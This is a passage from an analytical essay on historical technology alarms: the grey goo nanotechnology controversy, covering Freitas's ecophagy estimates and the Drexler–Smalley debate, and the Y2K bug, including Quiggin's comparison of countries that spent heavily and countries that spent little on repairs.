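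Joy wanted to "relinquish" the most dangerous lines of research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (October 2000) that the technologies were coming anyway and that ethical guidelines and oversight were better. Freitas and Merkle later went further, arguing that a ban would make the world more dangerous. They thought it would fail to stop the research and would mostly slow down the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences. Their second point depends on the first, because if a ban did work there would be less to defend against.

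In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny flying robots evolve, infect people and make them melt (University of Toronto Magazine). In January 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, published *The Big Down*, a critical report on nanotechnology. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the group was among the watchdogs that learned of such dangers from Joy's essay, and that it called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

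That spring, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared a grey goo nightmare. The Prince was concerned about nanotechnology, but in an article in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004 he denied ever using the expression. He also wrote that he did not believe self-replicating robots would devour the planet, and that such ideas belonged in science fiction. His denial spread less widely than the headlines. Three months later, Prost (2004), in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies*, a bulletin from the French embassy in London, still reported that the Prince had read *Prey* and then raised the possibility that grey goo might destroy life on Earth.

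In the same July article, the Prince passed on a suggestion that nanotechnology might bring upsets like thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. This started a second round of coverage. A scientist complained in Physics World that hardly a week went by without another scare story.

The best-known voices in this alarm were a computer scientist, a novelist, a campaign group and a prince who said he did not share the belief. Their alarm came, directly or through one another, from Drexler's 1986 scenario, and it added very little to his case. None of them had new evidence about whether such machines would work. Evidence on that question has to come from the technical argument, which a handful of people conducted at the same time, mostly out of public view.

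### How fast, and how hot

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, published the first careful estimates within weeks of Joy's essay. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) assumed the machines had been built and asked how quickly they could consume the biosphere. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He thought the smallest workable replicator might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing held the replicators back, a single one could then lead to the conversion of all living matter in a little over two hours. He then examined what would slow them down.

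Rock contains far too little usable energy to fuel the machines, so they would have to get their energy mainly from living things, which also supply carbon. The designs that engineers had sketched by then also needed a far higher proportion of sulphur than living matter or the Earth's crust contains, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A clever designer might avoid this delay by using less of the scarce elements.

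Distance matters more, because machines too small to fly fast would drift at about the speed of the wind, or 10 metres a second. From a single starting point, they would need about a month to cover the Earth. From 10,000 points spread evenly over the globe, they would need six hours. An accident in one laboratory would therefore spread much more slowly than an attack by somebody who had scattered the machines in advance.

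Freitas's most important limit was heat. Breaking and remaking chemical bonds gives off energy, and he took a figure of 100 megajoules (MJ) for every kilogram of new machine, about six times the energy in a kilogram of sugar. Converting the Earth's 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter would then release about 5 × 10^23 joules. In his model the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it warms. With its surface 4°C warmer than normal, the Earth would radiate about 10^16 watts more than it receives from the Sun. The time needed to get rid of the heat is therefore

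5 × 10^23 joules ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds

or roughly 20 months. Replicators could work faster only by making the planet hotter, and so giving themselves away sooner. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, when the machines convert the remaining half of the biosphere, at a range of temperatures and energy costs. These are some of his results:

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
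|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C above normal in his model) | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 27°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100°C | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

The slow figures assume that the machines waste a lot of energy. Drexler had estimated that very efficient ones, in which almost every chemical step was reversible, might in theory need only 0.1 MJ per kilogram. They could finish the last doubling in about 15 minutes without boiling the water they worked in. Freitas answered that nobody knew how to design such machines, and that early ones were unlikely to do much better than natural enzymes. His answer is reasonable, but it is a judgement about future engineering and doesn't show that the laws of physics rule out faster machines.

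Freitas's worst case was "grey dust", airborne machines made almost entirely of elements found in the air and powered by sunlight. Instruments could first detect them when they blocked about 1 per cent of the Sun's light, and three and a half hours later they would block all of it. This estimate ignores the time they need to spread, which would again be weeks from one release point. Freitas proposed launching defensive robots from a million sites, about one for every town, to lower a fine net through the whole atmosphere. Freitas and Merkle report Joy's objection that a shield of that kind would itself be too dangerous to deploy.

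Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every scenario he had examined early enough for defenders to respond. This assumes that somebody is watching and that the defences already exist, as he acknowledged in his recommendations. Although many of his numbers were reassuring, he called for an immediate international moratorium on building foraging replicators in hardware, constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite, and a long-term research programme on countermeasures.

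In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities, but had several concerns about his paper. Freitas's calculations put limits on how fast a disaster could unfold once the replicators existed, but could not give the probability that anyone would build them. He offered only the opinion that such replicators would take a long and deliberate effort to build and were very unlikely to arise by accident.

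### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, thought the machines were impossible. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon, and was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology. He raised two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001.

The "fat fingers" problem is a lack of space. Several atoms take part in any chemical reaction, and a machine that controlled each of them would need many tiny fingers around the same spot. Because the fingers are made of atoms too, they would be too thick to fit. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it, so the machine could not release it in the right place. Smalley wrote that putting every atom where one wanted it would take "magic fingers", a phrase quoted by the Foresight Institute, which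 Drexler had co-founded to prepare for the technology.

Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published the full exchange of four letters, two from each man, that December (Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). He said he had never proposed any fingers. In his design, an assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to a chosen place on the object being built. The atoms inside that molecule do not need to be held separately, because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes do something similar in living cells, as do ribosomes, which build proteins.

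Smalley accepted that tools like enzymes could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get them. Enzymes work in water and cannot make anything that is unstable in it. Smalley pointed out that biology, for all its variety, has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. A replicator that relied on enzymes would be a water-based life form, with all the weaknesses of one. If it did not use water, it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

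Drexler chose the dry alternative and asked readers to picture a factory instead of a cell, with computers for control, conveyors to carry parts and positioning devices to press molecules together. Molecules in an ordinary solution collide at random, so chemists must rely on differences in reactivity to get the right product. The factory's machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping each molecule away from everything except its intended partner. If a combination still gave the wrong product, the engineer could change the conditions or choose something else to make.

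In his last letter, Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. The atoms have to move through a complicated sequence of positions, and guiding them takes a large, carefully shaped group of surrounding atoms, very like an enzyme. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably without one.

By this point the two were arguing about how many useful reactions a machine can carry out in a vacuum by position alone, a scientific question that only experiments could answer. Drexler relied on theory and computer simulations, and Smalley on a working chemist's sense of how molecules behave. Both overstated their case. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which doesn't follow. Drexler said that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but that is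 weak evidence if nobody has built anything from it.

Partisans disagreed about who won the debate. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that no critic, including Smalley, had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. The Foresight Institute stressed that Smalley now agreed that assemblers could use tools like enzymes. Drexler does seem to have won the argument about fingers. But Smalley's concession covered only machines that work in water, which are much less frightening. Bacteria are water-based replicators, and they have not destroyed the biosphere in billions of years. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* used the same comparison to argue that assemblers, if anyone ever made them, would face limits that bacteria already face. If Smalley was right about chemistry, the remaining danger is an engineered germ, as in the debates over recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria.

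Neither man was a neutral judge of the danger. Smalley believed that frightening talk threatened public support for the field. He ended by describing a visit to schools near Houston, where he had read the 30 best student essays on nanotechnology and found that nearly half of the writers believed self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler warned of the danger, but he had also argued since the 1980s that the potential for abuse made vigorous American research imperative.

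### What Drexler withdrew and what he kept

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that useful molecular manufacturing does not require free-roaming replicators. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with fixed machinery inside it, could make atomically precise products and the parts for another factory. The number of factories could still double repeatedly, which would make the technology very productive. But each factory would be fixed in place and would stop when its owner stopped supplying it with prepared chemicals.

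Grey goo needs a great deal more. Freitas and Merkle give a list of five abilities that a single microscopic package would have to combine:

- moving through the environment;
- keeping out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light with a thin shell;
- carrying a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them;
- breaking down whatever it finds into simple ingredients;
- building new machines from those ingredients.

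A desktop factory needs only the last of these and a connection to a computer. Someone trying to make money from nanotechnology would therefore have no reason to work on the other problems, and would be very unlikely to solve them all by accident.

The Institute of Physics, which published the journal, announced that a pioneer had slain the grey goo myths, and some newspapers took this to mean that Drexler had withdrawn the alarm he raised. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), an article in the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, described a narrower change of mind. Drexler no longer pictured molecular manufacturing as a swarm of tiny self-copying machines, and he no longer thought an accident with such machines was the main thing to fear. He called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He also regretted the name, and thought fewer people would have noticed if he had called it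 "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

He continued to believe that molecular manufacturing was possible and dangerous, and he repeated that no physical law forbids runaway replication. He wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with such power in a world of economic and strategic competition. He still thought it would have been irresponsible in 1986 to describe the benefits without the risks.

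The argument from incentives is a good reason to doubt that grey goo would arise by accident, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone would build it deliberately, since a person who wants to cause a catastrophe has the motive that a manufacturer lacks. Programmers, for example, write computer viruses that earn them nothing. Freitas and Merkle took this threat seriously enough to keep recommending defences. The Foresight Institute had also drawn up safety guidelines against building replicators that could copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment.

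Drexler had also changed his mind earlier than the headlines suggested. By his account, researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than ten years before. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book he co-wrote, already treats accidents as apparently manageable and abuse as a far greater problem. He had therefore long been more worried about abuse than accidents when Joy's essay came out in 2000 and when the Prince made the front pages in 2003.

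### From robots to particles

The British government had responded to the fuss by asking the Royal Society, the country's academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their working group, which reported on 29 July 2004, saw no evidence that self-replicating nanomachines were possible and no serious interest among scientists or companies in making them. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) carried the subheading "No grey goo apocalypse likely, but still..."

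The remaining concern was about nanoparticles, tiny grains of ordinary materials that companies were already putting into products. Some substances behave differently when the grains are small enough, and few people had studied what they do in lungs or rivers. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for immediate research into these effects. It also recommended that British and European law treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, so that manufacturers would have to test their safety.

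*Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, described the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles as the one issue in nanotechnology policy on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming. Environmentalists worried about pollution, consumer groups about cancer, and business leaders about a public backlash like the European one against genetically modified food. Unlike replicators, nanoparticles existed, so toxicologists could test them.

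Drexler had introduced the word "nanotechnology" for machines that build with atomic precision, but by the early 2000s it covered a wide range of research on very small things, most of it unrelated to assemblers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that later looked into the field, notes that the broad sense includes carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, neither of which amounts to programmable manufacturing of large objects. Researchers in these areas could rightly say that grey goo had nothing to do with their work, but this did not settle whether Drexler's machines could be built.

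### A warning that nobody tested

The alarm faded without anyone settling whether grey goo could be built. There was no equivalent of the polyoma experiment, because the only direct test would have been to try hard to build a replicator. The disaster did not happen because no replicator existed. Precautions cannot explain its absence, since no country adopted the moratorium that Freitas or the ETC Group had wanted.

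Drexler and Joy warned that if people built free-living replicators, the machines might multiply out of control and produce grey goo. No one has built them, so there would have been no disaster since 2004 whether replicators are deadly or harmless. The lack of a disaster is therefore not evidence about how dangerous they would be, and grey goo should not be counted as a failed prophecy.

Drexler regarded assemblers as inevitable, but forty years after his book nobody has built one, which counts against the forecast that went with his warning. This is a fair precedent to cite against anyone who predicts a catastrophe from a machine that exists only on paper. Some of the 2023 AI warnings were of that kind, since they concerned future systems far more capable than GPT-4. Otherwise the cases differ. Smalley could tell schoolchildren that there would be no such monster because no one had made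 even a crude assembler. By 2023 several companies were selling working AI systems and spending heavily on stronger ones. A sceptic could still argue that the most dangerous systems would never arrive, but would have to explain where progress would stop.

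## The Y2K bug and the comparison of countries that spent much and little

Unlike grey goo, the fault behind the Y2K ("year 2000") scare already existed in millions of working computer programs, and anyone could test its effects by setting a computer's clock forward. The warnings also came with a date, which the 2023 warnings about AI lacked. Very little broke on 1 January 2000. Organisations had by then spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and people still disagree about whether the money prevented serious harm or the problem would have been minor anyway.

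### A missing century

In the 1960s programmers kept data on punched cards with 80 columns, and computer memory cost about a dollar per character. Writing 1968 as 68 saved two characters every time. Alan Greenspan, who much later ran the US Federal Reserve, wrote such programs. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, quotes him telling Congress that he had been proud of the saving, and that it never occurred to anyone that the programs would last more than a few years.

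Short years cause no trouble while every date in a calculation belongs to the same century. The payroll program at the German Opera in Berlin checked the ages of employees' children to decide which families should receive a subsidy. For a child born in 1995, the sum in the year 2000 should have been

2000 − 1995 = 5

With two digits it became

00 − 95 = −95

A program that ignores the minus sign calculates the child's age as 95. The opera's software treated such a child as 95 and denied the parents their subsidy.

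Software that stores two-digit years also compares dates wrongly, because 00 is less than 99. A credit card that expires in 2000 appears to have expired a century ago. Thomas recalled in an oral history from Columbia Engineering that in the late 1980s the stock software at a British grocer, probably Marks & Spencer, rejected a delivery of tinned meat because it read the use-by date of 01/00 as January 1900.

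Programmers could fix the dates in two main ways. They could store all four digits of the year, which meant changing every file and every connected system. Or they could keep two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and anything higher meant the 1900s. The rule was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Neither repair was hard to make in any one place, but remediation, as the industry called the work, was hard because programmers had to find every place that needed it. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, and many firms had lost track of the latest version of their own software.

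The fault could affect business software, such as payrolls, accounts and stock control, which uses dates constantly. It could also affect embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment such as lifts, pumps and power stations. People feared chip failures more, because they might cut off water or electricity.

### From conference joke to government programme

Robert Bemer, who wrote much of the business programming language COBOL, gave it a way to handle four-digit years in the late 1950s. He and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years in 1960, according to a timeline in Time, but in 1967 the US National Bureau of Standards, under pressure from the Pentagon, kept two digits. Bemer published a warning in 1979 that a program which dropped the first two digits "may well fail from ambiguity", but hardly anyone reacted.

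Peter de Jager noticed the fault in 1977, as a new computer operator at IBM. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, his manager laughed and told him it would not be a problem until he was 45. For years de Jager joked about it at conferences like everyone else. In September 1993 he published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade paper *Computerworld*. He compared his profession to a driver who can see the crash coming, and predicted that the repairs would cost billions of dollars and damage the industry's credibility.

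This forecast was sober, and it underestimated the cost. By the end of the decade, de Jager was warning that the world economy would stop and that people would have no water or power. This later claim was about machinery and the links between systems, and evidence that a software fault would be costly did little to support it.

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, made the best-known economic forecast. American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug* reports that he had doubled his odds of a severe global recession from 30 to 60 per cent. In July 1998 he raised them to 70 per cent. American Banker also reported that he thought banks might start the slump in 1999 by refusing credit to firms whose computers looked likely to fail, and that American output could drop by 5 per cent over one to two years. Most economists disagreed,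 and John Koskinen, who ran the American government's Y2K programme, told a conference that their consensus was a loss of 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*.

President Clinton had created Koskinen's council in February 1998, and the Senate set up its own special committee in April. Britain's budget that year gave £70 million to help smaller businesses. In December the United Nations gathered officials from about 120 countries. Koskinen later said that probably half of the officials weren't sure why they were there.

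Official forecasts were milder than the headlines. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that planes would not fall out of the sky and that a long nationwide blackout was unlikely. The senators expected some disruption at home and possibly worse abroad, but admitted they had no data to predict how much. Late in 1999 Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns" (CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*). The judgment that Y2K experts were simply wrong is based on de Jager and Yardeni and leaves out these officials, whose forecasts for the United States were close to correct.

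The committee afterwards put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Estimates of world spending are rougher. Tech Monitor reports $300 billion to $600 billion from Gartner, a research firm whose figures governments constantly quoted, and $297 billion from its rival IDC. Not all of this was extra money. According to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998), IDC estimated that Y2K work took only about 3 per cent of computing budgets and that companies paid for much of it by postponing other projects. Some of the money bought new equipment that firms would have needed eventually.

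### An experiment that nobody designed

A quiet New Year in a well-prepared country is weak evidence about whether the Y2K danger was real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repairs had a 90 per cent chance of preventing trouble if the danger was real. The probability of a quiet New Year is then 0.9 if the danger was real and 1 if it was not, a likelihood ratio of 0.9 that barely changes the odds. In a country that repaired nothing, a real danger might leave only a 10 per cent chance of a quiet New Year, so a quiet one there would cut the odds that the danger was real to a tenth of what they were.

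The unprepared countries are therefore the most important evidence. The date change reached every country within a day on 1 January 2000, and some had prepared far more than others. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

The Australian economist John Quiggin used this comparison to argue that most of the money was wasted. He had a stake in the answer because he had predicted in the press in 1999 that little would happen. His main example in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) is Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Its head thought that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Another Italian official had already apologised for starting "a little late", according to *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* in The Christian Science Monitor. Quiggin wrote that Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. A British task force advised travellers to stay away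 from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. Yet Europe's computers were visibly working before midnight reached New York.

Quiggin drew a second comparison from small firms in the countries that had spent the most. In a 1998 survey cited by the Senate committee, two fifths of American small businesses knew about the problem and planned to do nothing before 2000. The survey estimated that about 330,000 of them relied on computers so heavily that they would lose 85 per cent of their output or sales until they fixed a breakdown. If even a tenth of these had suffered one, 33,000 businesses would have almost stopped work in the same week, and people would have noticed.

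Koskinen's council answered that firms seldom report a fault they can fix quickly. Surveys before the rollover had found that over 70 per cent of companies had already had Y2K glitches, nearly all of them unknown to the public. Quiggin thought this answer undermined the council's own case. If small firms had waited for something to go wrong before repairing their systems, and had then repaired them so smoothly that nobody heard about it, this policy, known as fix on failure, had worked. He thought it would also have suited most systems in large organisations, apart from a few that had to run without interruption.

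### What a quiet 1999 could predict

Quiggin also argued that managers had the evidence before the rollover. Many programs look ahead, and for many organisations the financial year 2000 began during 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would happen in 1999. At most 65 per cent could then come later, so

later failures ÷ failures in 1999 = 65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9

or about two still to come for each one in 1999. Quiggin knew of no reported failure of a critical system that year. Twice zero is zero, and he took zero as the best estimate for 2000, even if everyone stopped making repairs.

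A count of zero critical failures only sets an upper limit on the expected number. If such failures occur independently, the 95 per cent limit is about three for 1999 and six for the period afterwards. Six failures worldwide would hardly have justified the panic, so chance does not seriously weaken the argument.

The 35 per cent figure is a bigger weakness. It covered failures of every kind, most of them in business software. Gartner's timeline, which the Senate committee reprinted, shows a separate spike for embedded systems at the rollover. A chip that reads only today's date gives no early warning, unlike a payroll program that plans next year's wages. The inference was therefore sound for accounts departments but weak for power stations. Quiggin also argued that a sensible engineer would not let a chip-controlled machine depend on a date that it lost whenever someone changed the battery.

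Many of the systems that got through 1999 without trouble had already been repaired, since most companies had aimed to finish by December 1998. A quiet 1999, like a quiet 2000, could therefore mean either that the repairs worked or that the problem was never serious. Quiggin's conclusion about *additional* repairs is persuasive, especially because some poorly prepared organisations had started their financial year 2000 without visible trouble, but it does not show that the earlier work was useless.

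Some Y2K failures also occurred before 2000. Cap Gemini, a consultancy, found that 7 per cent of 128 large American companies had run into Y2K problems by December 1997, and 37 per cent had by the following March. In the last days of 1999, some British card terminals that checked dates four working days ahead began to refuse valid cards, and shopkeepers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. These failures cost money but threatened nobody's life, which fits Quiggin's view of the problem better than de Jager's.

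### Faults found and faults missed

Martyn Thomas gives the fullest defence of the repairs, but he led Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and so had a personal stake in them. His best evidence comes from engineers who set a system's clock forward before repairing it. These tests showed what the unrepaired system would have done, so they do not depend on a comparison with systems in Italy.

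Chrysler shut an assembly plant in 1997 and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked up so that nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have calculated wages. A Swedish utility ran the same test on a nuclear reactor's computers in 1998, and the computers shut the reactor down. Visa found that 10 per cent of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

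The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its factory machinery. About 83 of them used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or roughly three, would have gone wrong in 2000. Although few were faulty, any one of them would have stopped a production line, because Kraft could not sell food that it might have undercooked. The company could find the faulty controllers only by testing them all.

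These tests show that the fault was real and expensive, but they are weaker evidence that it would have caused a disaster. Someone at Chrysler would have forced a door open, and a reactor that shuts down has failed safely. Thomas replies that Y2K differed from ordinary bugs because so many systems could fail at once. A grid can easily cope with losing one reactor, but it would have much more trouble if many shut down on the same winter night.

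Thomas also lists more than 30 failures after the rollover. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be 100 years overdue. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, though a faulty repair caused that failure.

In the most serious case, a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies were being born with Down's syndrome. Hospitals estimate the risk of the condition partly from the mother's age. PathLAN, a laboratory program used at nine hospitals, had handled mothers' dates of birth correctly for a decade but began mishandling them in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

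Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. A locked factory gate is obvious at once, but PathLAN went on printing results that looked normal, so staff did not know there was a fault to repair. Quiggin's cheap policy is dangerous for software of this kind. The expensive policy also failed in this case. Britain was among the best-prepared countries, but its programme missed one of the few faults that could do lasting harm.

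### Why the unprepared countries stayed calm

The lack of serious problems abroad surprised even the people who had organised the repairs. Asked how countries that started late had avoided them, a banker said, "That question is plaguing all of us" (*Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*). *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, offered several explanations, and there is other evidence for or against each.

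Bulgaria and Vietnam plausibly had fewer computers to go wrong. Quiggin calls this explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more of the faulty code.

Italy had also done more than its reputation suggests. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body that the United Nations sponsored to coordinate the work, divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, as a crude stand-in for its number of computer systems. The figures that the Center published, and that Thomas reproduces in part, include these:

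| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 per telephone line |
|---|---|
| Sweden | $318 |
| United States | $195 |
| Italy | $97 |
| Venezuela | $38 |
| Bulgaria | $2 |

Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, so it did take some action. But the index covers only 1999, and the Americans had started years earlier. Their full $100 billion comes to about $580 for each of their 172 million lines. If Italy spent little before 1999, the true ratio was closer to six to one, which supports Quiggin's argument.

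But late starters got far more for their money. In 1996 firms expected to pay $1 to $2 to repair each line of code, and more than $4 as programmers grew scarce. Instead, automatic tools cut the price to a few cents. At those prices a country could spend a sixth as much as the United States and repair just as much software. It could also use the early starters' lists of faulty devices and ignore the rest. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much each country repaired, which greatly weakens the comparison between big and small spenders.

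Quiggin makes the good counterargument that if late starters could borrow the fixes so cheaply, Australia should have waited and done the same instead of spending A$12 billion. Somebody had to develop the tools first, and American banks could hardly have waited, but that doesn't justify the decision of every country that started early.

Foreign companies did some of Italy's repairs. When the country's new Y2K coordinator called the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) explains that multinationals had been working with the utilities for some time and apparently nobody had told the government. Motorola, for example, paid for overtime to keep Italian paging and radio networks running. This explanation is more credible because American embassies had heard the same from multinationals by November 1999, and the US government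 decided not to evacuate its citizens because of it. It does not account for small shops and schools, which no multinational was helping.

The committee also thought it had underestimated the repairs of the last two months, but it gave no measurements, and this explanation helped excuse its failed forecast. The Cooperation Center's forecast offers some independent support. From September 1999 the center had relied on reports from national coordinators, whom outsiders tended to dismiss as self-serving, and had predicted few or no serious disruptions.

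Many organisations abroad set their clocks back. A machine whose clock is set to 1972 can run for another 28 years before the clock reaches 2000. The committee rightly counted this as a temporary repair, but it also supports the sceptics. If a machine runs without ill effects when its clock is set to the wrong year, it never needed the right year, and an expensive repair would have been a waste. Russian and Ukrainian power stations instead ran their faulty automatic systems by hand.

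None of these countries is a clean test. Italy had many computers but repaired many of them, while Bulgaria repaired few but had less to repair. Small American firms come closest, because they worked in a highly computerised economy and many planned to do nothing. Even they benefited, though, when suppliers corrected standard software. The comparison is strong evidence that neglecting ordinary systems would not have caused a national collapse, but it cannot show what would have happened to an American bank that repaired nothing.

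IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries and estimated that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, as Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers* reported. IDC's team leader pointed to Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam as a guide to what would have happened with less preparation. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that those countries depended much less on technology (Barton, in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*). He was right that they are a poor comparison for the United States. Even so, IDC's overspending figure is only about a quarter of its estimate of total spending, whereas Quiggin's view is that most of the money was wasted.

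### Chips that did not know the date

People feared a general collapse mostly because of embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. The Senate committee reported that by the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 per cent. A British government campaign had put the number of embedded systems in the world at around 7 billion. Based on that total, the expected number of failures would have fallen from between 140 and 210 million to 70,000.

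Most chips do not need the date. The New York Review of Books explained that a video recorder flashing 12:00 is not keeping track of the time, let alone the year, and that a car's next service is usually set by the distance or hours it has run. When a chip did have a date fault, the usual result was a wrong entry in a log rather than a power cut. The Cooperation Center complained afterwards that people had too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

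A collapse also required each failure to set off others, which did not happen either. Thomas, who had strong reasons to stress the danger, concedes that systems were less tightly connected than people had feared, and that the threat "had been exaggerated to some extent" by salesmen, headline writers, sects and people trying to get managers to act.

The warning of collapse was therefore probably a false alarm, but the warning about business software was largely sound. The repairs prevented real harm, though it would mostly have been missing wages, rejected cards and wrong bills.

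Whether the spending was reasonable at the time is a separate question. The Senate committee judged it necessary based on testimony from 1998 and early 1999, before the better tests of chips. People close to the machinery were unsure until the end. When someone at a conference a few weeks later asked Joe Weiss, an electricity researcher, why he had not promised that the grid would hold, he said, "We did not know that it would work." Quiggin replies that the logical case against the chip scare was available by early 1999. He is right about the argument, but an engineer in charge of a power station could reasonably have wanted tests as well.

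### When waiting makes sense

The two sides are closer than their slogans. Quiggin never proposed leaving critical systems alone, and in *Y2K*, a blog post 25 years after the event, he agreed with his commenters that repairs to such systems in big organisations had been a success. The remaining dispute is over everything else, and a simple rule covers most of it. It pays to check and repair a system in advance if

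cost of checking and repair < probability of failure × cost of failure

Gartner estimated that recovering from a critical failure would cost a firm between $20,000 and $3.5 million. If one system in twenty would fail and checking each one cost $10,000, the expected loss from leaving a system unchecked would range from $1,000, far less than the cost of the check, to $175,000, far more. Small firms could therefore have been right to wait while large ones were right to repair.

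The rule works only if the owner notices the failure, and PathLAN's users did not. It also depends on help being available. If systems at thousands of firms fail on the same morning, programmers become scarce and every repair takes longer. Quiggin expected failures to be spread over months, as the financial ones largely were.

### Why overspending was safe

Few managers can have made this calculation with only their employer's money in mind. Quiggin thinks they had more to fear from doing too little than from doing too much. His argument can be set out as a table:

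| | If the danger was real | If the danger was small |
|---|---|---|
| Manager repairs everything | Quiet New Year, and credit for it | Quiet New Year, and credit for it |
| Manager waits to fix on failure | Breakdowns, blame and perhaps a lawsuit | Quiet New Year, and a modest saving |

A manager who repaired everything would come out well whether or not the bug proved serious. One who waited would gain a little if it proved harmless, but could lose their career if it didn't. Nobody seems to have sued a company for spending too much on Y2K, whereas some forecasts of the cost of lawsuits over failures reached $1 trillion. American juries are hard on firms that ignore a known risk, and every juror would have heard of Y2K.

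Other pressures had the same effect. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients to get their critical systems certified. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body whose official advice included checking the microwave ovens.

He believes that lawsuits also explain why the panic was confined to English-speaking countries, where it is easier to sue for negligence. The spending figures don't fit this explanation. Sweden spent more per telephone line than the United States, and the Senate committee noted that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States. These countries relied heavily on computers, which seems to predict spending better than the risk of lawsuits does. Fear of blame may still explain why American and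 Australian managers checked so many things that could not have mattered.

The same incentives affected what experts said. According to Umpleby, a manager of a large British Y2K project privately expected small effects but kept this from senior managers because he needed their support to make the changes. If many experts did the same, they expressed more alarm than they felt, and an outsider who counted worried experts would have overestimated the danger.

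### Credit for everyone

The top row of the table also shows why the argument never ended, since a successful repair and an unnecessary one both lead to a quiet New Year. AP's *Despite early smooth sailing, experts say the bug will still bite* reported that by the following day some people were already calling the bug an exaggerated waste of money, while experts replied that the vital systems had survived because programmers had worked on them hardest.

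Governments did little to settle the question. Australia's report on its programme was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs and benefits. The American council's final report was about 30 pages and mostly described the council's own work. Companies had no reason to publicise their faults, and 32 countries reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, even though reliable news services had found many in some of them. The missing reports make the smaller harms almost impossible to count, but they hardly affect the conclusion about collapse, because a national blackout would have been impossible to hide.

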